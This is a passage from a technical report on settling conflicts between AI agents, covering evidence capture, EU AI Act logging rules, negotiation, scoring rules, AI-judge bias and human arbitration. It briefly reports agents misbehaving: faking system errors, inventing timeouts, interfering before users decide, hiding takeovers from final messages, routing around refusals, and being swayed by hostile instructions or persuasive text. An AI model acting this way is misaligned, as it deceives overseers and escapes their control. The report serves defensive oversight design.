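The reasoning an agent wrote while working is good evidence of what it had noticed. For example, the ClashBench agent that called a live recording a stale placeholder had clearly seen the file. But a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its choice, so reasoning that mentions no bad motive is only weak evidence that there was none.

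Investigators should give the least weight to an explanation that an agent gives after the dispute. The model generates a plausible account from the same transcript the investigators have, and an attacker who is steering the agent may control what it says. Investigators can still check the claims in the explanation. If B reports that no jobs were running, for example, they can check the saved list of database connections. They should question a copy of the agent restored from the snapshot, so that their questions don't enter the original's memory.

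An arbiter should not rule against one agent solely on another agent's word, because a false accusation can obstruct a rival just as a needless pause can.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules on logs and evidence for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as safety components of regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that maintains a shop's orders table probably isn't. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use may be both.

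| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months and report serious incidents | The same dates |
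| 73 | Providers report serious incidents, and don't alter the system while investigating until they have told the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published by the EU in July 2026 and available on EUR-Lex. It did not change Article 73, so the general starting date in Holistic AI's *Article 113* still applies to that article. But it did postpone other rules, including those that classify a system as high-risk. Article 73 is therefore formally in force but may have almost nothing to apply to before December 2027. The law doesn't state this explicitly, and a company with a serious incident would be taking a risk by relying on this interpretation.

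Many existing systems will not have to follow the rules until later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

Most conflicts between agents would not be serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, up to ten days for a death, and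 up to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

Under the same article, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect later findings about the cause. It does not need their permission, and nothing in the wording forbids pausing the system. Killing an agent and losing its memory is harder to reconcile with the rule. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If a deployer can't reach the provider, the duties in Article 73 pass to the deployer, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. The law set a deadline of August 2025 for the final guidance, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026)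 notes that the Commission had still not published it in late July 2026.

Even when all these rules apply, they won't give an arbiter everything in the evidence list. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. A company could probably comply without recording delegation chains or messages between agents.

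### Storage, privacy, secrets and delay

Text is cheap to store. A long agent session of 500,000 tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, so 1,000 such sessions a day come to about 366 gigabytes in six months. At two cents per gigabyte per month, that costs just over $7 a month. Snapshots are much larger. Ten a day from machines with 64 gigabytes of memory would reach 117 terabytes in six months, at about $2,340 a month. Deleting snapshots after 30 days unless a dispute is open reduces this to about $384 a month.

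Logs also collect personal data, such as the names and addresses in every customer record an agent reads. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, data protection law overrides the six-month minimum where the two conflict. The log can often record a row's number instead of its contents. Where the contents matter, the software can encrypt each customer's details with a separate key and later destroy the key. The details become unreadable, but the linked hashes still match because they cover the encrypted text. A company should check that its regulator accepts this as deletion.

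A policy also needs a way to suspend routine deletion, and a regulator may require this. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order companies to keep data it needs. Such a company might, for instance, provide both an agent and the model it runs on.

Memory snapshots often contain passwords and access tokens in readable form. A snapshot of an agent with administrator rights can be as dangerous as the account. The organisation should encrypt the snapshot, store it where neither team's agents can read it, and require two people to open it. Tokens that expire within an hour are mostly useless to a thief after that. Investigators should remove secrets from the working copy they give the arbiter and leave the original unchanged.

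The objection about delay is more serious because copying 64 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second takes about a minute, during which an attacker sending out 50 megabytes per second could steal more than 3 gigabytes of customer data. Pausing the agent first stops it without erasing its memory. The enforcement layer should also save the list of open connections and block outgoing traffic before it starts copying. These steps may not stop jobs that the agent has started elsewhere or an attacker with a second way in. If damage continues after the pause, the security team should shut down whatever it must and accept the loss of evidence.

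### Capturing evidence in the orders database

If B's upgrade is routine, B waits until 14:40 and the ordinary log is enough. If the upgrade closes a security hole under attack, the restart will happen during A's migration and will erase the server's memory. At 14:10, the enforcement layer holds the restart and gives it a number. A has finished ten of its 40 batches. The capture then goes as follows:

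1. The enforcement layer saves the server's list of connections, locks and running commands.
2. It copies both agents' working memory. B's copy includes the status page that B checked for running jobs. The page showed none, but it had last refreshed at 13:58, two minutes before A started.
3. It copies A's temporary files and any messages waiting for either agent.
4. It saves both agents' permissions and their delegation chains, including who ordered the upgrade.
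5. A finishes its eleventh batch at 14:11 and pauses. The enforcement layer takes a snapshot of the table, with 1.1 million of its 4 million rows converted.
6. It sends the latest code from the log to both teams and releases the restart.

The first four steps fit into the minute that A needs to finish its batch, and many storage systems can take the snapshot in seconds because they copy only what changes afterwards. The status page shows that B made an honest mistake, and someone should fix the page. After the restart, the enforcement layer counts the converted rows again. If there are still 1.1 million, the restart probably only delayed A. If there are fewer, the payments team can restore the missing ones from the snapshot.

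## Settling a dispute by negotiation, fixed rules or an AI judge

Once both agents are paused and the evidence is saved, the dispute still has to be settled. Calling an engineer every time would be slow and expensive, so most designs start with a method that doesn't need a person. The agents can negotiate, software can apply a fixed rule, or an AI model can review both agents' positions and choose between them.

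### Negotiation on a simulated power network

Poudel and colleagues had their cost agent and reserve agent bargain over one hour of the simulated day, in 20 trials of each of three methods. The agents had opposite battery settings of 337.5 kilowatts and also disagreed about the diesel generators. The cost agent aimed to draw 600 kilowatts from them, and the reserve agent aimed to keep them off to save fuel. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept their objectives private.

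In direct negotiation, the agents exchanged offers. In mediation, a third agent collected the offers and proposed compromises. The procedural method replaced the mediator with a formula. In each round, an agent decided how far to move towards the latest compromise, and a tool calculated how it could move that far while giving up the least.

The formula makes each new compromise, c, a weighted average of the two current proposals, x₁ and x₂:

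c = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

The software calculates an agent's weight, w, by dividing the distance from the agent's first proposal to the previous compromise by the distance from its current proposal to that compromise. An agent that has halved its distance gets a weight of 2, so agents gain influence by moving closer to the compromise.

Suppose the generators count as one quantity and the batteries as another. The first compromise is the midpoint, with 300 kilowatts of diesel power and idle batteries. The cost agent then lowers its diesel request to 300 kilowatts but keeps its battery request, and the reserve agent changes neither of its requests. The cost agent's weight rises to 1.34, while the reserve agent's stays at 1. The new compromise is about 172 kilowatts of diesel power, with the batteries discharging at 49 kilowatts. The cost agent has given up diesel, which matters less to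 it, and gained some battery power.

This kind of bargaining is useful only when the agents have at least two things to trade. If they dispute a single quantity and both move straight towards the midpoint, the weight each one earns exactly offsets its concession, so the compromise does not change.

| Method | Cost agent's success | Reserve agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
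| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A score of 1 is the best possible result for an agent and 0 is the worst. All three methods scored above the midpoint. Direct negotiation reached deals that neither agent could improve on without hurting the other, but its results varied most between trials. Poudel and colleagues also judge it the least fair. The averages don't show this, since the gap between the agents is smaller with direct negotiation (0.07) than with mediation (0.12). Any unfairness must therefore be in individual trials that cancel out when averaged.

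In the trials the researchers describe in detail, direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The formula produced no agreement within the ten-round limit because the reserve agent refused to let the batteries switch from charging to discharging. The software then imposed its last compromise. A negotiation therefore needs a default result, and the choice of default will influence the bargaining because an agent that the default favors has little reason to concede.

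### What agents can bargain away

In the five-round trial, the agents agreed to switch the generators off and discharge the batteries at 99 and 136 kilowatts. The reserve agent had first wanted the batteries to charge. Saving all the diesel may have been worth it, but nobody asked the reserve agent's principal. The speed contest that Anthropic's agents arranged among themselves had the same fault.

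The instructions in the power study encouraged concessions. They warned the cost agent that without an agreement in ten rounds, "you will not be considered in the future". They also told it not to directly accept a setting larger in absolute value than its own ideal for that device. The limit ignored direction, so an agent that wanted to discharge a battery at 150 kilowatts could agree to charge it at 150.

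Some models also give way easily to argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 model set-ups on difficult appeal cases. Each set-up decided the cases and was then shown its own answer, followed by a one-sided argument for the opposite result. GPT-5.1 changed its answer in 6% or 11% of cases, depending on how much reasoning it could do, compared with 55% or 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90% for Mistral Small. An agent in direct negotiation receives one-sided arguments in every round, so a team could lose a dispute just because its agent runs on a model that is easy to sway.

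Each principal should therefore set limits, such as the lowest battery charge it will accept, before the agents negotiate. The enforcement layer can then reject any deal outside those limits, even if the agents agreed to it. Both principals should also receive the terms of the deal.

### Scoring conflicting claims

A fixed rule isn't open to persuasion in this way. The rules for choosing which agent pauses already settle many disputes over resources, but disputes over facts need a different kind. Shared memory often keeps whichever claim arrived last, even if the earlier one was right.

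Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose giving each claim a score from 0 to 1:

Ψ = (R + C + T) / 3

R measures how recent the claim is. It starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours by default. C scores the evidence. The software gives a database record 0.90, a tool's output 0.85, a document 0.75 and an agent's bare assertion 0.30, then multiplies this by the evidence's relevance. T is the share of the agent's earlier claims on the same subject that proved correct when someone outside the system checked them, so a good record in coding doesn't count on a medical question. A new agent starts at 0.5, and an inactive agent's score drifts back towards 0.5.

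The software stores an agent's stated confidence but leaves it out of the score, because an agent could simply claim to be certain. Repeating a claim doesn't help either, because the software freezes an entry if its value keeps flipping back and forth. If two scores differ by less than 0.05, the software leaves the dispute unresolved, keeping the existing claim active and storing the new one as a pending alternative.

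In the orders database example, suppose agent B has recorded that no jobs are running on the server, based on the status page, last refreshed at 13:58. At 14:10, a monitoring agent reads the database's own list of running jobs and reports a migration in progress. Six of B's ten earlier claims about the database were right, and the monitoring agent is new.

| Claim | R | C | T | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
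| No jobs running (status page) | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Migration running (database) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The gap is about 0.02, so the software leaves the dispute unresolved and B's wrong claim stays active. The 24-hour half-life is far too long for this kind of fact. With a half-life of ten minutes, the status page's R falls to 0.44 and its total to 0.60, and the database record wins easily. The enforcement layer should also hold any action that depends on an unresolved claim. Otherwise, B could restart the server while its claim is still in dispute.

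Jlassi and colleagues compared their method with keeping the latest claim. A wrong overwrite happens when the correct value is among the claims but the software selects another.

| Test | Method | Cases decided | Correct when decided | Wrong overwrites among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Latest claim | 89.5% | 38.4% | 12.2% |
| Question answering | Score | 20.6% | 42.2% | 3.9% |
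| Synthetic agent memory | Latest claim | 96.6% | 58.8% | 23.3% |
| Synthetic agent memory | Score | 57.7% | 69.2% | 12.7% |

The score roughly halved the rate of wrong overwrites in the synthetic test and cut it by two-thirds in question answering, but it left many more cases undecided. When undecided cases are counted as errors, accuracy in the synthetic test fell from 57% to 40%. The small accuracy gain in question answering and the gain in a third test, on social media rumours, could both be due to chance. The method suits records in which a wrong entry does much more harm than a delay, provided that someone deals with the undecided cases.

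It also depends on agents labeling their evidence honestly. An agent with a valid signing key could describe a guess as a database record and get 0.90 instead of 0.30, so the software that fetches the evidence should label it.

Submitting the same claims one at a time always gave the same final result. Submitting them simultaneously never reproduced that result in two of the three workloads, because the software sometimes marked a different claim as active. A rule with no randomness can still give different results if the order of processing varies.

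### Processing order and replay

Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in disputes over resources when they reordered identical requests. An agent on a faster connection could win repeatedly without a better claim.

To avoid this, the software can collect the requests made during a short interval, compare them against one saved state, and choose winners by a priority that doesn't depend on arrival order. Chen and colleagues tried three such priorities: a fixed ranking, a rotating one and a lottery. They also tested rejecting every contested request and processing requests one at a time. Across 28,800 trials, the final positions depended on arrival order only when requests were processed one at a time.

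Rejecting every contested request also removes the effect of order, but it stops most of the work. When six agents had to pass through a doorway, only 31% reached their goals in time with rejection, against 90% with the lottery. Rejection also left 69% of the agents unable to move at least eight times in a row, against 7% with the lottery. This is a good reason to have a rule for deciding who resumes whenever both agents are made to pause.

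One-at-a-time processing did about as well as the lottery in the doorway, with 90% of agents reaching their goals, but the lottery has the advantage of not rewarding speed. These agents followed scripts, however, and the researchers found no contests for the same place in earlier runs with real language models. The results show how the rules work but provide little evidence of how AI agents would respond to losing.

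A fixed rule also lets people replay a decision. Chen and colleagues' software saves the whole state of the simulation at the start and records every later change. A separate program then applies those changes in order and compares the result with saved checkpoints, all 156 of which matched. The program uses the models' recorded answers instead of calling the models again, since they might answer differently. For a lottery, the software must draw the numbers before it looks at the order of the requests, and it must save those numbers.

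A successful replay shows that the record is consistent, but the rule that produced the decision may still be bad. Chen and colleagues' journal also leaves out the world's fixed settings. A policy should require the version of the rule to be saved with each decision, so that an arbiter reviewing it later knows which rule was in force.

### Conflicting instructions within one agent

An agent's own instructions may also conflict. If the platform team tells B to finish the upgrade by 14:30 and never to interrupt a running job, B has to break one of the two.

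*Who Decides the Trade-off?* (Yamazaki, 2026) reports 2,956 trials of this kind of problem on two leading models. When the agents had no guidance about which constraint to give up, their choice depended on the random sampling used to generate text, and they deviated from their principal's intent in 84% of trials. Adding one fallback instruction cut that to zero. In this case, the instruction could be "If you can't do both, wait and report the delay."

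The improvement was fragile, because a single hostile instruction overriding the fallback raised the rate from zero to 100%. Yamazaki therefore proposes that the principal commit to the trade-off in advance and the system enforce it whatever the prompt contains. The fallback sentence is easy to add and belongs in every agent's instructions, but the enforcement layer must also hold B's restart.

Agents may also hide such a conflict. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), a GPT-4o banking agent faked a system error when pressed to release information it had to protect, then resumed normal work once the user backed off. Agents with incompatible constraints in the study also invented timeouts and audit restrictions. If an agent tells an arbiter that a technical fault prevented it from complying, the arbiter should check the logs for that fault.

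### An arbiter agent that acts only in conflicts

Fixed rules work badly in situations nobody foresaw. A language model can read an unusual dispute and apply a general policy to it, which is the main argument for an AI judge.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends a dedicated arbiter agent that stays out of normal work. When an agent asks for arbitration, the arbiter looks up the relevant policy and sends its decision to the agents involved. It refers conflicts it can't resolve to a person. AWS warns against sending every interaction through the arbiter, which would slow everything down, and against building separate conflict rules into each agent, which would make decisions inconsistent. It also recommends tracking which pairs of agents conflict most often, since improving coordination between those pairs would prevent the most disputes.

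The arbiter is weak in one respect: it acts only when an agent asks. In ClashBench, most agents that reported a conflict to their user interfered before the user could decide, and they might also interfere before an arbiter could decide. The enforcement layer should therefore detect the conflict, hold the contested actions and call the arbiter itself.

AWS suggests using confidence scores to choose between conflicting decisions. Jlassi and colleagues' reason for leaving out self-reported confidence applies here too, and *S5-SHB Agent* (Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for it. In its simulated smart home, the agents' median confidence was 0.90 both in normal conditions and when the researchers injected faults such as smoke and gas leaks.

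### A safety rule first and a model second

The smart home has separate agents for matters such as safety, energy and climate. When two of them send different commands to the same device, the system goes through four steps:

1. If one command comes from the safety agent, that command wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model chooses, using the sensor readings, the residents' preferences and the agents' priorities.
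3. If the model fails to decide, software compares the agents' past records, with 60% of the score for the record and 40% for priority.
4. If that also fails, the agent with the higher fixed priority wins.

The order is sensible because no argument can override the safety rule and because the home keeps working if the model is unavailable. Residents can adjust the balance between comfort and energy saving, but not the safety thresholds.

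The first step requires a lot of trust in the safety agent, because anyone who took it over would win every dispute. Tying the rule to a measurement would be safer. The same home has a separate detector that responds to smoke or carbon monoxide above fixed levels without consulting any agent, and a policy for other systems could copy that.

A less obvious problem with the third step is that it would penalize an agent that other agents often obstruct. An agent's record is the share of its commands that the system accepted, reduced according to how often the agent was in conflict. Since the system accepted 99% to 100% of commands, the record mostly reflects those conflicts.

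Rangila and colleagues report that the system resolved every conflict, but this means only that one command won each time. They don't say how often the model made the choice or whether it chose well. The study used a simulated household and models from one company, so better evidence about AI judges has to come from elsewhere.

### Favouring their own kind

AI companies often use language models to compare other models' answers, and researchers have studied these judges' errors in some detail. The judges usually choose the better of two texts. Deciding which agent may restart a server is a different task, but a model would probably make several of the same errors.

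One problem with AI judges is favouritism. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. To separate bias from quality, they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Each judge favoured its own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A plausible reason is familiarity, since the judges could more easily predict text from their own family. Those models date from 2024, but the problem persists. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a November study of medical answers, all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

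In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models scored lists of story elements chosen from a common pool, so writing style couldn't reveal the source. Here, by contrast, the models' general preference for their own lists disappeared once the researchers allowed for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between lists, with at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. But labelling a list "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, whoever had made it.

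Together, these studies suggest hiding the parties' names and writing style from the judge. Each agent could fill in a standard form with its instructions, the action it wants and references to the log, instead of writing a free statement. The judge should also come from a different model family than either agent, unless both agents come from the same family.

### Sensitivity to order and persuasion

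Some AI judges change their decision when the same two options appear in the opposite order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), however, reports that this bias has almost disappeared from 2026's language-model judges. Length, emotional tone and appeals to authority still affect their decisions, according to the same paper.

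The choice of model probably explains much of the disagreement. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever answer came second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), small and cheap models had the most position bias. Because arbitration is rare, using the cheapest model for it saves an organisation little money and risks more biased decisions.

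The legal experiment by Suttle and Lillis comes closer to a dispute between agents. Each AI judge read the facts of a hard case on which real appeal judges had disagreed, along with two opposing arguments written by models of different skill. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge and in 58% with GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting.

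Skill in arguing also affected the result. Across all pairings, the more persuasive advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. A judge should prefer better arguments, but much of the advantage probably came from presentation, because giving the advocates the arguments from the real case barely narrowed the gap. A judge that is hard to sway isn't always a good one. GPT-5-nano was among the least affected by the advocates' skill, apparently because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones.

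Mathematics problems give a clearer test because they have right answers. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 AI judges were susceptible to persuasive language and often gave inflated scores to wrong solutions that contained it. If an AI judge allocated resources, teams would soon learn to write instructions such as "describe every task as urgent".

The judge should see both sides at once, because the Claude models that so readily abandoned their own answers had seen only one side. The enforcement layer should ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the two sides the second time, and send the dispute to a person if the answers differ. Even with the most consistent judge in the legal experiment, about one hard case in nine would go to a person. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so the judge should cite the log entry and the rule it relied on, and people should review a sample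 of its decisions.

*Judge AI* (2026) concludes from a single case that GPT was a worse judge than professional judges. It suggests that AI might one day settle low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. In disputes between agents, ordinary software can apply such rules more cheaply and give the same answer each time. A model is more useful for deciding whether an unusual case falls under a written rule.

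### Matching the method to the dispute

| Dispute | Best method | In the orders database |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses a resource first | Fixed rule | B waits until 14:40 unless its task is on the list of exceptions |
| Which claim is true | Direct check, then scoring | Software asks the database whether a migration is running |
| How to balance several adjustable things | Negotiation within limits | The agents agree on when and for how long A pauses |
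| Whether a written rule covers an unusual case | AI judge | A model reads the security notice behind the upgrade |
| Whose instruction counts | A person | A manager over both teams decides who controls restarts |

The fixed rule is enough for the routine upgrade, and negotiation could make things worse. If the agents split the difference between 14:10 and 14:40, B would restart the server at 14:25. The upgrade would be 15 minutes late, and the restart would still interrupt the migration.

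Negotiation is useful when the teams have more than one thing to trade. Suppose the platform team needs the upgrade finished by 14:30 and can do it in either one ten-minute restart or two five-minute ones. The payments team will let A pause between batches, but for no more than six minutes at a time. The agents could agree on two short restarts, and the enforcement layer would reject a single long one even if A accepted it.

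The AI judge is worth using if the security notice is ambiguous. The principals' list gives priority to patches for holes under attack, and the notice might describe attacks only as "expected within hours". The judge should read the original notice, because B's summary may exaggerate. If the judge's two answers differ, the question goes to the on-call engineer. If the engineer doesn't answer, it is safer to treat the patch as urgent. Because the migration runs in one-minute batches, an unnecessary pause delays A by only a few minutes, whereas wrongly postponing the patch could leave the server open to attack for half an hour.

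## Arbitration by people and disputes between different principals

Some disputes need a person to decide them, but people are slower than software and only a few will be on duty. A policy therefore has to state which disputes go to them, how long the agents may have to wait, and what happens if nobody answers. If the agents belong to different organisations, both sides must also accept the person who decides.

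### Which disputes should reach a person

A dispute should go to a person when a wrong decision could do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of customer records. A person is also needed when the principals never agreed whose instruction counts, such as when two teams both claim control over restarts. Disputes that the software rule has repeatedly failed to settle should also go to a person, since another attempt will probably fail in the same way.

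A party's objection should also be enough to bring in a person if it cites evidence the arbiter can check, such as a log entry that contradicts the ruling. If a complaint without such evidence were enough, every losing agent could demand a person.

Microsoft has published escalation triggers for agents that share a code repository. Automation should stop if a pull request (a proposed code change) conflicts twice after attempts to update it, if required checks fail twice in the same way, or if two agents propose incompatible fixes for one alert. Software can apply these triggers without judging the merits of the changes. The repository also lists which team owns which folders, so a dispute over security code can go straight to the security team. The triggers don't mention irreversible harm, so a team using them for a live database would have to add a trigger for it.

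Sorting actions by risk in advance is easier than judging each dispute as it arrives. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes how the automation company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security and permission changes. The percentages will differ at other companies, but the same three criteria apply to conflicts between agents.

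### Whether a person should decide every dispute

Some designers want a person to decide every real contradiction between agents. They worry that software will reconcile conflicting results and present the outcome as if the agents had agreed. The worry is reasonable, given how often ClashBench agents left a takeover out of their final message. But a notice to both principals would also reveal the conflict, without delaying the work.

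The opposite view is that asking people to decide constantly defeats the purpose of automation. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* makes this argument about approvals in general, saying that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent needs permission for every command and file change. People who have to approve too much also stop reading carefully, so sending them every decision can make those decisions worse. A sensible policy reports every conflict to the principals but asks a person to decide only those that meet a trigger.

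### How many people arbitration takes

Suppose an organisation's agents have 40 disputes an hour, and a person needs six minutes to settle each one. That makes 240 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy four people fully. But disputes arrive irregularly, and time spent idle in quiet spells can't be recovered, so four people would fall further and further behind.

If software settles 80% of the disputes, eight an hour reach a person. They take 48 minutes, so one person can handle them and is busy 80% of the time. That sounds comfortable, but a simple queue model gives a long average wait:

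average wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

Here ρ is the share of time the person is busy, μ is the number of disputes the person can settle in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. The average wait is 0.8 / (10 − 8) = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. The decision takes another six minutes, so an average dispute takes half an hour.

| Share settled by software | Disputes an hour reaching people | People on duty | Average wait | Average time to a decision |
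|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 5 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 60% | 16 | 2 | 11 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 80% | 8 | 1 | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 1 minute | 7 minutes |
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |

In this model, disputes arrive independently and some take much longer than others. If each took exactly six minutes, the 24-minute wait would fall to 12. Real waits could be longer, since one faulty setting might cause dozens of conflicts at once.

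A second person nearly eliminates the wait, but covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees. Improving the software rule may be cheaper. However, one person could no longer keep up if the share of disputes settled by software fell from 80% to 75%. Handling urgent disputes first also helps. If two of the eight disputes each hour are urgent, the urgent ones wait an average of six minutes and the others 30.

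### How long a freeze must last

A pause or freeze must last until someone decides the dispute. When software settles 80% of disputes and one person on duty handles the rest, one in 20 takes more than 90 minutes. A ten-minute pause would expire before the person decides in 72% of cases. Once a dispute joins the queue, the enforcement layer should extend the pause to a deadline based on the actual waiting time.

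The routine upgrade in the orders database example shows why some disputes should never be queued for a person to decide. If agent B's restart went to a person at 14:10, the decision would arrive at 14:40 on average, just as A's migration was due to finish. If both agents stopped to wait, A would still have 30 minutes of work left at that point.

The policy also needs a substitute arbiter and a default decision. For urgent disputes, the enforcement layer might call the on-call engineer immediately, call a deputy after five minutes and apply the default after ten. The default should be the option that is easier to reverse, which isn't always to keep waiting. An indefinite freeze can do serious harm and rewards a party that wanted nothing to change. If B's patch might be urgent, the default is still to install it.

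### What happens when people approve in a hurry

Several studies from 2026 suggest that a person's approval is often a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

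Anthropic was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may do better when their own data is at risk. Even so, the drop from 17% to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

A randomised experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), also found that participants approved between 40% and 67% of the actions in permission prompts that went beyond the user's task, depending on the set-up. The rate was highest among people who had written their own permission rules. They saw only the actions that needed approval under those rules, so the result doesn't prove that writing rules made them careless.

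Users who review an agent's actions can be poorly informed as well as tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, which spares them hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given them enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that script to run.

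In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled how reviewer fatigue affects safety. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. If the decline starts after 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions get through when the reviewer is sent all 125 test actions, compared with 42% when the reviewer is sent only the riskiest 64%. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by burying one harmful request among many harmless ones.

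The result follows from an assumed decline in reliability that nobody has measured in real reviewers of agents, but it is still a useful warning for staffing. An arbiter who handles eight disputes an hour sees 64 in an eight-hour shift, and in Turan's model their reliability would have fallen to 22% by the end. Settling a dispute in six minutes is different from clicking through prompts, but changing arbiters every three hours or so would be an easy precaution.

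### A case file for the arbiter

The arbiter should receive a short case file that explains the choice and its effects. Anthropic found that users who approve 97% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents to them. Rejecting a plan may just mean preferring another approach, but a plan at least gives the user something to assess. For an ambiguous security patch in the orders database, the file might look like this:

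| Item | Entry at 14:12 |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Should B restart the server now or wait until A finishes at 14:40? |
| Agent A | Payments team's migration; 12 of 40 batches complete; can pause within a minute |
| Agent B | Platform team's security upgrade; notice expects attacks "within hours" |
| If B restarts now | A pauses and resumes afterwards; no data lost |
| If B waits | Server stays vulnerable for 28 minutes; nobody can undo a theft of data in that time |
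| Already tried | Exceptions list doesn't clearly cover the patch; the AI judge gave two different answers |
| On hold | B's restart; A is still running |
| If nobody answers by 14:20 | A pauses and B restarts |

The file extends Microsoft's short escalation report, which covers what conflicted, what the agents tried and which options exist. It gives both agents equal space and links to the evidence. It should separate facts that software has checked from claims by the agents. It should also stay short, because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. The study also recommends showing whether an action can be undone.

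The enforcement layer should build the file from its own records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns of attacks that present reviewers with harmless-looking summaries. It also describes agent platforms that let people do more than approve or reject an action. With Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, a person can change an action's details before it runs. An arbiter should likewise be able to order two short restarts instead of one long one, or ask for a missing fact.

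*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends reviewers who have the relevant expertise and don't benefit from approving the result. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on finishing a migration shouldn't decide whether it continues.

The ruling should state the outcome it forbids. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route. A ruling that B may not use the restart command would still let B switch the machine off and on. "B may not interrupt this server before 14:40" covers both actions, and the enforcement layer can apply it to any command that would interrupt the server.

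### MPAC and agents with separate principals

Separate organisations have no common manager to settle a dispute between their agents. MPAC, the protocol that Qian and colleagues published in April 2026, relies instead on roles and procedures that everyone accepts on joining. A program called the coordinator receives all the messages, puts them in order and enforces the rules. A dispute goes through these steps:

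1. Each agent declares an intent, which includes its goal, the resources it will touch, its priority and an expiry time.
2. The coordinator compares the declared resources. If they overlap, it sends a conflict report with the type of conflict, its severity and the agents involved.
3. Each agent marks the report as seen, accepted or disputed, and can explain its position.
4. An owner or a designated arbiter may resolve the dispute. After escalation, only an arbiter or whoever received the dispute may do so.
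5. If nobody decides within the time limit, the coordinator freezes the contested resources and rejects further changes to them.

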